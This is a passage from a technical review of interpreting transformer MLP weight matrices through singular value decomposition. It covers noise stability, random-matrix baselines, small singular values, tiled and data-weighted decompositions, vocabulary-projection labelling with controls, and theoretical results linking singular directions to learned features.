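and the same holds for the output directions. In the example, g is 0.01 and ‖E‖ is 0.005, so the right-hand side is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. For a single triple further down the list, the relevant gap is the distance to the nearer neighbour.

The singular values in the bulk of a gate projection are close together. A random matrix of the same shape has 4,096 singular values in a range of 128τ, so the average gap is 0.031τ. Rounding the weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit release format, changes a typical entry by about 0.0015τ. For the whole matrix, ‖E‖ is roughly 0.28τ, nine times the average gap, so Wedin's bound gives no guarantee for any single direction in the bulk. For an outlier 5τ from its nearest neighbour, the bound limits the rotation from the same rounding error to about 3 or 4 degrees.

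Wedin's bound describes the worst case, but rounding errors are closer to random. How much two neighbouring directions mix depends on the error along that pair, which is about the size of the error in one entry. A first-order estimate for a random matrix gives a typical rotation of 4 degrees from 16-bit rounding and about 20 degrees from 8-bit rounding. At 4 bits, individual directions in the bulk would hardly be preserved. Labels assigned to bulk directions in a heavily quantised model therefore can't be relied on to apply to the original.

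A practical check is to add noise, recompute the SVD and compare:

```
U, S, V = svd(M)
repeat 10 times:
    E = normal random matrix, same shape as M,
        standard deviation = 0.01 · std(M)
    U2, S2, V2 = svd(M + E)

    for each single direction i:
        record the largest |V[:, i] · V2[:, j]| over nearby j
    for each group of directions a to b:
        record the smallest singular value of V[:, a:b]ᵀ V2[:, a:b]
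```

The code compares each direction with several nearby ones because noise can swap the order of two triples. The score for a group of directions is the cosine of the largest principal angle between the old space they span and the new one. If two directions score low separately but their plane scores near 1, it makes sense to study the plane and avoid naming either direction. The same comparison uses U for write directions.

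The noise level of 1% is arbitrary. If the developer has published intermediate checkpoints, comparing two from late in training is more informative, since both are working versions of the model. Passing such a test is a minimum requirement, because the singular directions of a random matrix also pass if the noise is small enough.

### Comparing the outliers with the data

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, checked whether singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur edges correspond to directions that matter in real inputs. They studied BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, of which only Llama has a gated MLP. They estimated τ from each matrix's entries, partly because regularisation had greatly shrunk some of Llama's matrices.

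For each weight matrix, they ran text from Wikipedia or a collection of books through the model and recorded the vectors x that the matrix received. From these they computed the activation covariance, which is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ, where x̄ is the mean input. Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector. The overlap for the k-th input direction of the weight matrix is its largest cosine with any of them:

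O_k = max over j of |v_k·f_j|

A random direction would score about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions and about 0.06 in Llama's 4,096, simply because there are so many eigenvectors to choose from.

In BERT's tenth block, the matrix that reads the residual stream into the MLP had outliers at both ends of its spectrum. Directions at both ends had overlaps with the data above 0.5, and the overlap was considerably lower in the bulk. The output matrix of Pythia's attention block had no outliers and negligible overlap. Pythia's matrices had no overlap at the start of training. After 1,000 steps, the directions with large singular values overlapped with the data, but those with small singular values did so only late in training.

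These results support using the random baseline to find where training has changed a matrix, but they are weaker evidence about features. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms of the form δxᵀ, where x is an input, so every plain gradient step adds multiples of inputs to the rows. Learned directions would therefore align somewhat with the main directions of the data whether or not they meant anything. The eigenvectors are also perpendicular by construction and can mix several features, as singular vectors can.

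In Llama's tenth block, the MLP gate and up projections had outliers with strong overlap, including read directions whose singular values lay below the lower edge. The down projection had no small outliers and showed minimal overlap. Staats and colleagues suspect that some of its weights are redundant because it follows the product of gate and up values instead of a separate nonlinearity.

O_k uses the input side of a matrix, and the input of the down projection is the vector of hidden values. The low overlap therefore concerns patterns over 14,336 hidden units, while the write directions are on the output side of each singular triple. So the measurement doesn't show that read directions in a gated MLP are trustworthy and write directions are not. Testing the write directions would require comparing them with the covariance of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

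The contrast also varies with depth. The results for block 15 closely resembled those for block 10, but in block 5 the smallest singular values of the down projection did overlap with the data. All three blocks are in the first half of a 32-block model. The free scale of each hidden unit affects the spectra of both the up and down projections, so only the result for the gate projection is independent of it.

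### Small singular values

Interpretability work usually starts from the largest singular values and ignores the rest. The overlap at the smallest singular values suggests that this misses some learned structure. Square matrices have a lower edge of zero, so no singular value can fall below it. But a random gate projection starts with all its singular values well above zero, so a direction falls below 56τ only if training shrinks it.

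Such a direction can still matter if the residual stream varies a lot along it, because a triple's contribution also depends on the inputs. A small outlier may arise because the MLP has learned to weaken a strong signal without removing it.

Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type in Pythia and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity a lot for every type of matrix. For the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Small Singular Values Matter*, reports that removing values outside the random baseline's range raised perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. It also gives a linear random-matrix model of how the directions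 of small singular values can carry more information than those of larger ones.

Pythia's MLP has no gate, so the removal result may not carry over to the gate and up projections of newer models. Each group contains about a hundred triples per matrix, so the experiment shows that the directions with the smallest singular values matter as a group but cannot identify any single important direction among them.

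Another experiment fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning left accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but removing it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. According to the published version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups in the fine-tuned model.

Staats and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values, and they warn that pruning an aligned model might undo its alignment. The difference could also be because fine-tuning after the removal gives the model a chance to repair the damage. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning, and it did not measure alignment. It is still a good reason to examine both the largest and smallest singular values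 in a chat model.

An experiment in their appendix further complicates the baseline. They trained two small image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. After they removed 80% of the total singular value mass from the first two layers of each, the normal network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had apparently learned to rely on details of the random weights. A matrix that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly can therefore be essential to the network even though it contains no learned structure.

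### Decomposing the matrix in blocks

Manvi and Tajreen split the matrix into blocks of columns, which they call tiles, and decompose each one separately. The down projection of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 columns, so the default tile width of 512 gives 18 tiles. They compute their energy figures from the top two singular triples of each tile, which give 36 directions in total.

The measure in those figures is the "energy lift" of a write direction u, which is the average of (u·y)²/|y|² over 16,384 tokens minus the same average for a random direction. Here y is the layer's output.

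Because the whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, the scores of 36 of them add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Tile directions can overlap, so this limit does not apply to them.

| Layer | Whole-matrix lift | Total over 36 directions | Tiled lift | Total over 36 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 43% | 0.126 | 454% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 58% | 0.107 | 385% |
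| 12 | 0.015 | 54% | 0.122 | 439% |
| 18 | 0.016 | 58% | 0.172 | 619% |
| 25 | 0.013 | 47% | 0.013 | 47% |

Because of double counting, the tile directions appear to account for up to six times the layer's total output. In the extreme case, 36 copies of one direction that carries 17% of the output would score 0.17, about the best result in the table, while leaving 83% of the output unexplained.

The default settings give a budget of 36 directions, but the search over tile widths could have changed it in some layers. Halving the width would double the budget to 72 and lower the ceiling to 0.014. Several of the whole-matrix scores are above that ceiling, so the budget must have been smaller than 72 in at least those layers.

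The tiles are also hard to justify in principle. Shuffling the hidden units does not change the write directions of the whole matrix, but it changes which units share a tile and therefore changes the tile directions. The paper does not report whether the energy lift stays high after a shuffle. If it did, as seems likely, the original tiles would be no more meaningful than any other samples of 512 units. Different samples would have similar top directions because the units share a few dominant ones.

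Manvi and Tajreen also report coverage, which is a better measure. For each token, they pick the eight most active tile directions, fit the layer's output as a combination of them, and subtract the score of a random set. Overlapping directions don't inflate this measure. With two triples per tile, coverage of the down projection's output was 28% in layer 0, 54% in layer 6, 50% in layer 12 and 29% in layer 25. Using 16 triples per tile, or 288 directions in all, barely changed the result, and in layer 6 coverage fell to 53%. Most of the added directions must have been redundant or poorly chosen. The coverage test doesn't include whole-matrix directions for comparison, so it can't show whether tiling is better.

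The last test adds twice the direction u to the residual stream after the MLP and measures how the scores of all possible next tokens change. It then compares these changes with the vocabulary projection of u, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Rank correlation for down-projection directions |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
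| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.91 |

The high value in the last layer is little evidence about tiles, because only a normalisation and the unembedding follow that layer. Adding almost any vector there would change the token scores roughly as its vocabulary projection predicts. The low values in the first six layers are more interesting. Later layers transform what these layers write so thoroughly that the tokens in a direction's projection do not indicate how the direction affects the prediction.

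Tiling passed in all 182 combinations of matrix and layer, but the criteria are lenient. The steering test requires only a rank correlation of 0.05 or an overlap equivalent to two shared tokens in the top 20, and the first six layers are exempt. According to the paper, another check almost always holds by construction. The search for a passing variant also includes changing the tile width. For the gate projection, the paper reports only that all 26 layers passed. The whole-matrix SVD remains the better-defined starting point, although these weaknesses don't show that the tile directions are useless.

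### Weighting the matrix by the data

If one is willing to run the model, there is a more principled way to account for what a matrix does in practice. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x in a sample of text. (This equals the activation covariance if the inputs have mean zero.) The average of (vᵢ·x)² is then vᵢᵀCvᵢ, and the i-th triple contributes this much to the average squared length of the output:

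sᵢ²(vᵢᵀCvᵢ)

One can rank the singular directions of M by this contribution instead of by s. The ranking requires one pass over some text, but the directions still come from the weights alone.

Data-weighted SVD goes further and decomposes the matrix M C^½, where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Write tᵢ for its singular values, pᵢ for its output directions and qᵢ for its input directions. If C is invertible, the original map becomes

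Mx = t₁p₁(r₁·x) + t₂p₂(r₂·x) + … with rᵢ = C^(−½)qᵢ

Each coefficient rᵢ·x has a mean square of 1, so tᵢ² is the average squared output along pᵢ. Keeping the first k terms gives the rank-k matrix whose outputs match the real ones on that text with the smallest mean squared error. Researchers who compress language models use variants of this method because plain truncation of M may keep directions that rarely appear in the inputs.

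The method makes interpretation harder because the vectors rᵢ are generally not perpendicular and there are now two candidates for the read direction. The matrix measures the input along rᵢ, while Crᵢ is the pattern that tends to be present in the input when that measurement is high. In the toy gate projection with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), suppose the inputs have a mean square of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second, with no correlation. Scaled to length 1, r₁ is then (0.64, 0.77) and Cr₁ is (0.09, 1.00), 34 degrees apart. Plain SVD gives (0.71, 0.71). Each of these three directions could have a different list of nearest tokens.

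The data-weighted write directions of the down projection are the eigenvectors of W_down C W_downᵀ, where C now describes the hidden values. This product is the average of yyᵀ over the MLP's outputs y, so principal component analysis of recorded outputs gives the same directions without using W_down. The free scale of the hidden units doesn't affect these directions, because it doesn't affect the outputs. But the method is then an analysis of activations, so its results depend on the choice of text.

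Data-weighted SVD also favours signals that occur often. A signal of strength 20 that occurs on one token in 10,000 has a mean square of 0.04, while a signal of strength 1 on every token has a mean square of 1. The method would rank the constant signal far above the rare one, even though the rare one may well be the more specific feature. Plain SVD treats rare and common inputs alike because it uses only the weights. The data-weighted formula for r also divides by the square roots of C's eigenvalues, so directions that the sample hardly covers become very noisy.

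Reranking the weight-based directions by their average contribution also favors common signals, but it changes only the order of the list, so a rare feature's direction remains available further down. It also makes directions with inflated importance easy to spot. The direction with the largest contribution may reflect a nearly constant component of the residual stream, and the tokens associated with a matrix's first singular direction are often uninformative. For a specific task, one can instead train a mask to select the triples needed for that task.

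## Reading a direction through the vocabulary and through examples

A direction can be stable and carry much of a layer's output, yet have no known meaning. To label it, researchers usually apply vocabulary projection and look for what the tokens at each end of the ranking have in common. Alternatively, they can find the text passages on which the direction is most active.

### From a direction to a token list

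```
G = unembedding · diag(final_gain)     # one row per token
remove reserved and barely trained tokens from G

for each direction v:
    z = G · v                          # one score per token
    top    = 20 tokens with the highest z
    bottom = 20 tokens with the lowest z
    label each list separately, allowing "no common theme"
```

The model normalises the residual stream a final time before the unembedding, so G includes the gains of that normalisation. Cleaning the vocabulary first helps, because tokens with long rows tend to get larger dot products. Avrahamy and colleagues mask "glitch tokens", which are so rare in training that their rows can have extreme lengths. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports about a thousand reserved entries that decode to empty strings in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

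For a write direction, each token's score is the amount by which adding the direction to the final residual stream would change that token's logit, apart from the final division by the root mean square.

Read directions are less straightforward. Dar and colleagues start from the token scores z = Gx that a residual stream vector x would produce. If a matrix H undoes G, so that HG is the identity, then x = Hz and

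v·x = (Hᵀv)·z

The layer's reading along v is therefore a weighted sum of token scores, with weights Hᵀv. Dar and colleagues use the product Gv instead of these weights. They found that when H is the pseudo-inverse of G, which is the natural choice, the largest weights represent the vector poorly, so a short list of top tokens is misleading.

The plain product measures something slightly different from the weights given by the inverse. Suppose "coffee" has the row (1, 0), "tea" has the row (0.8, 0.6), and the read direction is (1, 0). The plain product gives scores of 1 and 0.8, because the layer responds when the stream contains either token's direction. The inverse gives weights of 1 and 0, because the reading always equals the score for "coffee". Both are correct, but a label based on the plain product will tend to be broader.

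A short list also leaves out most of the direction. When Millidge and Black tried to recover a singular vector from its own top tokens, the result had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original, so it captured only about a quarter of the original's squared length. *From Weights to Concepts* reports the same problem in CLIP, where the concepts nearest to a direction were coherent but reconstructed it badly, even with 50 concepts instead of five. A direction for "a red apple" might get only the label "apple" or "red".

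That paper addresses this by approximating each direction as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. Its algorithm adds one concept at a time, scoring each by how well it matches the part still unexplained and how similar it is to the concepts already chosen. These sums reconstruct the directions much better than the nearest concepts do. However, a coherent label isn't good evidence that the direction has a single meaning, because selecting for similar concepts partly produces that coherence.

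### Both ends of a direction

Since the sign of a singular triple is arbitrary, either end of a direction may come out at the top. In GPT-2, Millidge and Black often found a theme at each end of a direction, typically two aspects of one broad subject. In one attention head, the two themes were opposites, fire and ice. Millidge and Black suggest that opposites can share a direction with little downside because they rarely occur together.

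The two ends of a direction can also have unrelated themes, so the share of directions counted as having a theme depends on whether one end is enough or both are required. If each end had a 70% chance of having a theme, independently of the other, 91% of directions would have a theme on at least one end and 49% would have one on both.

Avrahamy and colleagues use the skewness of the token scores to distinguish the two ends of a direction. Skewness is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. They apply this measure to parts of a neuron's up row, where the sign matters because a negative reading reverses the neuron's output. They then describe positive and negative activations separately.

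### The GPT-2 labels

Millidge and Black labelled 960 read directions of GPT-2 medium by hand, which took about six hours. At that speed, labelling the 393,216 directions of Llama 3 8B would take about 2,460 hours. Because hand labelling is slow, they also tried automatic labelling with an instruction-trained version of GPT-3.

They framed the task as a verbal aptitude test, with example lists and answers. GPT-3 either named a theme or answered that there was none. They then prompted it again to check any theme it had proposed. A direction counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a theme and the check confirmed it.

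| | By hand | With GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| MLP matrices | input | input and output |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| Directions in total | 960 | 4,320 |
| Criterion | about 70–80% of the tokens fit one theme | GPT-3 names a theme and its check accepts it |
| Change with depth | almost steady rise | from about 40–50% interpretable to 80–90% |
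| Change with rank | low for the first direction, then high, then falling | about 70–80% throughout |

The theme was often a topic. In one MLP block, for example, one direction was mainly about politics and the next about online businesses. Early layers had more directions for punctuation, word endings and fragments of words. MLP directions beyond about the hundredth tended to have no recognisable theme.

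The first direction was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. This is probably because the residual stream has a large component that is nearly the same on all text, and training aligns the first direction with it. The pattern may not be specific to language. Brown, who co-wrote *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), reports that the first direction was also systematically less interpretable in image networks. In the image classifier VGG-16, it tended to respond to a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share.

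Millidge and Black reported that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. They gave it mostly negative examples to prevent this, but with too many, it rejected every list. An example that mentioned fire could also lead it to see fire in unrelated lists. The checking step removed some invented themes but also some sensible ones. Millidge and Black had no correct answers to compare the labels with, found their own labels debatable, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's.

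They also call the disagreement about rank "a major inconsistency". False positives could explain at least part of it. Let p be the true share of directions with a theme, h the chance that the labeller recognises a real theme, and f the chance that it invents one. The observed share is then

ph + (1 − p)f

If, for illustration, h is 95% and f is 60%, a fall in p from 80% to 40% appears as a fall from 88% to 74%, which noise could easily hide. Measuring f would have required running the same prompts on lists known to be meaningless.

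The example answers in their prompts were inconsistent. One described a list as mostly prepositions, although only five of its 15 entries were. Another gave the answer "no shared semantic meaning" for a list in which ten of the 15 entries, including "balloon", "flying" and "Wings", concern flight or wind. Those ten entries make up 67% of the list, just below the threshold for the hand labels, so a slightly more lenient reader would have counted it. The reported percentages are therefore best treated as rough.

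### Stronger baselines

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes in the lists. This shows that the lists depend on training, but it is a weak test of the SVD. Training moves the weights towards directions that are common in the residual stream and related to tokens, so many other directions computed from the same trained matrix might also produce coherent lists.

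Three better controls start from the trained model:

```
V = top 30 read directions of W                 # d × 30
rotated   = V · random 30 × 30 rotation
mixed     = Wᵀ · random normal vector, scaled to length 1
principal = top 30 principal components of the inputs to W
```

The rotated directions span the same space as the singular directions. If labellers found as many themes among the rotated directions, the space would be meaningful but the individual singular directions would have no special status. Rotating only within groups of directions that have similar singular values should make little difference, because slight noise in the weights could cause the same rotation.

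The mixed directions are random blends of real neurons' read weights. Writing g for the random vector, the SVD gives

Wᵀg = s₁(u₁·g)v₁ + s₂(u₂·g)v₂ + …

so a blend leans towards the top singular directions without being one of them. This control tests whether the SVD finds more meaning than an arbitrary combination of the same neurons. Real single neurons should be part of the comparison too, since the case for singular directions was that neurons mix more concepts. For image networks, Brown found singular directions at times more interpretable than neurons, but this was a qualitative impression.

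Comparing the singular directions with principal components of the activations tests whether the weights provide information beyond what is in the data. Latent semantic analysis finds topical groups of words by applying the SVD to a table of word counts per document, so a list of words about politics can come from simple statistics about which words occur together. If the principal components gave equally good lists, the themes in the singular directions' lists would be weak evidence about what the MLP computes.

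The labeller should see all the lists in random order without knowing their source. It can also be shown the first 20 tokens of a list and asked to pick the next 20 from a set that includes decoys. A theme that the labeller has merely imposed on the first 20 should not help it much with the next 20. Millidge and Black used none of these controls, so their results don't show whether singular directions are easier to label than other directions from the same weights.

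Another option is to score the lists without a labeller. Avrahamy and colleagues use excess kurtosis, the average of ((z − μ)/ς)⁴ minus 3, where z is a token's score and μ and ς are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It is zero for a normal distribution and high if a few tokens have extreme scores. They tested it on "concept vectors", neurons that earlier work had identified as representing a single concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

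This comparison is partly circular, because concept vectors stand out by the patterns in their vocabulary projections. Kurtosis can also be low for a good list. If 20 of 50,000 tokens scored five standard deviations above the mean of the rest, and the rest were normally distributed, those 20 would fill the top of the list, but the excess kurtosis would be only about 0.2. At 15 standard deviations, it would be about 17. Kurtosis is therefore useful for comparing groups of directions but less useful for dismissing a particular one.

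### The unembedding has directions of its own

Some of the coherence may come from the unembedding matrix used for the projection. Miyashita applied the SVD to the unembedding matrices of three models and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 directions. Many lists had a clear theme, even though the analysis used no MLP weights. One list from GPT-OSS-120B contained software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Gemma-2-2B had one list of plural French adjectives and another of adverbs such as "Ironically" and "inevitably".

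Miyashita measures coherence by the average cosine between the unembedding rows of the 20 tokens.

| Model | Tokens × width | Average coherence | Highest coherence | Theme of the most coherent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and common short words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | 0.39 | 0.88 | English printed with the old long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

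(The text of the paper gives 0.66 for some other Qwen directions, so the maximum in its table seems slightly off.)

The selection method raises these scores because the tokens on a list all have a large component along the same direction, which makes their rows similar. If each row has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction and the rows are otherwise unrelated, their cosines with one another are 0.25. Any component that all tokens share raises the scores further. Miyashita reports no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so the lists themselves are better evidence than the scores.

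To see how this affects MLP labels, write the SVD of G as a sum of terms t·pqᵀ, where each p is a pattern over tokens and each q is a direction in the residual stream. The vocabulary projection of an MLP direction v is then

Gv = t₁(q₁·v)p₁ + t₂(q₂·v)p₂ + …

Every token list is thus a blend of the unembedding's own patterns, and those with large singular values get more weight. In Gemma-2-2B, the second singular value is about 107 and the twentieth about 32. If v has a component of 0.1 along the second direction and 0.3 along the twentieth, their contributions are 10.7 and 9.6. The second pattern influences the list slightly more, although v points three times as strongly along the other direction. (These are singular values of the stored matrix, without the final gains.)

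For a write direction in the last layer, this weighting is appropriate because the model applies the same matrix to whatever the layer writes. For a read direction, it can distort the label, since the MLP computes v·x without using the unembedding. One could test for this by randomly flipping the signs of v's components along q₁, q₂ and so on, which keeps the size of every contribution but changes how they combine. If the scrambled directions had themes as often as the original ones, the themes would probably come from the unembedding.

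A direction's label can also change if the unembedding changes but the MLP stays the same. Miyashita found almost no difference between the unembeddings of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the token lists for several directions changed from brackets and punctuation to words from several languages. Labels from a base model may therefore need checking before use on its chat version.

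### Early and late layers, reading and writing

An MLP's output can affect the prediction directly, by remaining in the residual stream until the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later layers write. Vocabulary projection measures only the direct effect. This effect dominates in the last few layers because few layers follow them. This fits the steering results of Manvi and Tajreen, where token lists predicted a direction's effect far better in the last layer than in the first six.

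A read direction has no direct effect on the output, so its token list depends entirely on the assumption that earlier layers store information in roughly the same form as the final layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. It also describes work on multilingual models whose middle layers operate in an abstract space centred on English before the last layers return to the target language. A direction that matters for an answer in French could therefore produce a list of English words.

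Some of the information a layer reads, such as position in a sentence or whether a quotation is still open, has no natural token. The tokens nearest to a direction that represents such information may be arbitrary, or a labeller may find a theme in them that is unrelated to the direction's function.

In the earliest layers, the residual stream still resembles the embedding of the input token. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so projecting an early read direction through the unembedding can still make sense. Llama 3 8B has separate matrices, so the input embedding is the more sensible choice for its early read directions. For similar reasons, Avrahamy and colleagues analyse layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B but layers 18 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. Another option is to train a correction that maps each layer's residual stream to the final layer's format,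 which requires running the model on text.

The rise in interpretable directions with depth in GPT-2 may therefore occur because later layers have more meaningful directions, or just because the projection suits those layers better. If the projection were the only cause, write directions should be easier to label than read directions, but Millidge and Black saw no clear difference across the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, the share of interpretable directions in the output matrix even peaked in the middle layers and then fell, and they had no explanation for this.

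### Labels from text

One can label a direction from its activity on text, which doesn't depend on the unembedding. For a read direction v, one runs the model on a large sample of text, records v·x at every token, and collects the passages with the highest and lowest values. For a write direction u, one records u·y instead, where y is the MLP's output. Passages from the middle of the range are useful too, because the extremes may share a theme that most of the direction's activity lacks.

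The passages where a write direction is most active show when the layer writes along it, while its top vocabulary tokens show what this does to the prediction. The two can therefore suggest different labels and both be accurate. For example, if a direction is most active after "once upon a" and its top token is "time", the passages would suggest the label "openings of fairy tales", while the vocabulary list would suggest words about time. A mismatch is more worrying for a read direction because both labels are supposed to describe what the layer detects.

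*From Weights to Concepts* checked its labels by retrieving the images most similar to each direction from a collection of 12 million and having a vision-language model rate how well they matched the label. The scores were consistently high in the four layers studied, especially the last. But CLIP is trained to put images and text into one shared space, so labelling its directions with text concepts is much safer than doing the same in the middle of a language model.

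Avrahamy and colleagues ran a stricter check on gated language models, using parts of single neurons instead of singular directions. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector towards directions with high vocabulary kurtosis while staying close to the original vector. A language model described each resulting direction. From that description, a separately prompted model wrote texts that should activate the neuron and neutral texts that should not. The description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts meant to activate it.

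In Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of descriptions passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma-2-2B, 46% passed in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18. The random baseline passed 17–25% of the time, well above the test's nominal false-positive rate of 5%, so a single pass is weaker evidence than the nominal rate implies. In a separate test, a judge matched activating texts to one of five descriptions and was right 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

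They also tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B that repeatedly takes the top tokens from a neuron's vocabulary projection, but it did no better than chance. Most labels for singular directions also rest on the top tokens alone, so they may also be unreliable.

They compared complete neuron descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B by showing a judge a text that activated the neuron and asking which of two descriptions explained it better. On texts of moderate activation (ranks 100 to 500), their descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons against those from an elaborate method based on activating texts. On the most strongly activating texts, their descriptions nearly tied with those from a baseline that combined such texts with vocabulary lists.

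This comparison doesn't show whether labels from weights are better than labels from text. The method finds its directions from the weights alone, but the model that described them saw both their top 50 tokens and their most activating passages. The result supports splitting a neuron into many directions and using both kinds of evidence to describe them. Using both would also be a sensible default for singular directions.

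### Gated models

There still seems to be no direct counterpart to the GPT-2 labelling study for singular directions in gated MLPs. Manvi and Tajreen study a gated model but explicitly make no claim about human-readable concepts. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* decodes singular vectors into tokens in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, but these are singular vectors of a linear map that reproduces the model's computation on a single input, not of the weight matrices.

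A replication with proper controls would be fairly small. Thirty directions from each of the three MLP matrices in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, with one token list for each end of a direction, would give 5,760 lists. The rotated, mixed and principal-component baselines would bring the total to 23,040, which a current language model could label fairly cheaply.

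## When a singular direction can coincide with a feature

Token lists and text examples can suggest what a singular direction means, but they don't explain why it should match a feature. Proofs of such a match exist for networks without nonlinearities and for a simplified attention head. A gated MLP breaks several of the assumptions used in each case.

### Linear networks

The simplest case is a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity, y = W₂W₁x. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how gradient descent trains it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They assumed whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the correlation matrix between inputs and target outputs. The SVD of that matrix splits it into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength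 s.

From suitable small starting weights, the modes develop independently. If q is the strength that the network has learned so far for one mode, then

τ dq/dt = 2q(s − q)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The value of q rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at s. Starting from q = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ, so the network learns strong relationships first.

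Each mode also becomes a singular triple. The read directions of W₁ are the input directions of the modes, and the write directions of W₂ are their output directions. The hidden patterns of the two matrices also match, so each mode passes through the network without mixing with the others. In one simulation, a tanh network followed similar learning curves, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

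Even here, a mode need not be what we would call a feature. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are separate input coordinates, and their target outputs are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6. The stronger mode's input direction is dog + cat, and the weaker mode's is dog − cat. The network first learns what the two animals have in common and then what distinguishes them, so no singular triple represents dogs alone.

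### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for networks with nonlinearities. For each of n training examples, let ∇f be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input of a given layer. The average outer product of these gradients is

A = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

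The top eigenvectors of A, the average gradient outer product, are the directions in which a small change to the layer's input changes the output most, on average. The neural feature ansatz states that WᵀW is proportional to A, or in later versions to a power of A. Taking a power leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, and the eigenvectors of WᵀW are the read directions of W. If the ansatz held exactly, we could find the directions to which the rest of the network is most sensitive from the weights alone.

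Their own experiments used fully connected networks, but Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the ansatz has also held empirically in convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. These experiments started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights before computing WᵀW, which makes a match more likely. In a classifier trained to detect lipstick in photographs, WᵀW gave high weight to the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test images lowered accuracy by 27 points, compared with less than 4 for replacing the lips.

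A high correlation between whole matrices says little about individual directions, however. Compare:

```
| 1.1  0   |        | 0.9  0   |
| 0    0.9 |        | 0    1.1 |
```

Their entries have a correlation of 0.96, but their top eigenvectors are perpendicular.

Tansley and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds for linear networks with L layers if the power is 1/L and neighbouring layers start out balanced (W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, and so on). With weight decay, it holds eventually from any start. They also gave a simple nonlinear counterexample:

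f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

A network with two hidden units computes this if their input rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). WᵀW is then the identity, so the SVD doesn't determine the read directions. If all four sign combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, A has eigenvectors along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The natural features are x₁ and x₂, since the network thresholds each separately, but neither WᵀW nor A singles them out.

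Tansley and colleagues then add a third hidden unit with input row (1, 1) and an output weight of zero. The ansatz now holds exactly, and the top read direction of W lies along (1, 1), but only because of the third unit, which contributes nothing to the output. So WᵀW can match A perfectly without the read directions being features.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the ansatz with an exact condition. Let hᵢ be the vector that enters the matrix on example i, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If training with a classical weight decay penalty of strength λ has converged, then

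WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

For a read direction v with singular value s, this implies

λs² = −(1/n) Σ (v·gᵢ)(v·hᵢ)

A singular value is therefore large if the inputs have a component along v and increasing that component would lower the loss. A corresponding equation for WWᵀ covers write directions. The theorem applies to any matrix that the network uses only to multiply activations, including all three matrices of a gated MLP. In image classifiers with five hidden layers, the two sides of the theorem's equation generally matched more closely than those of the ansatz.

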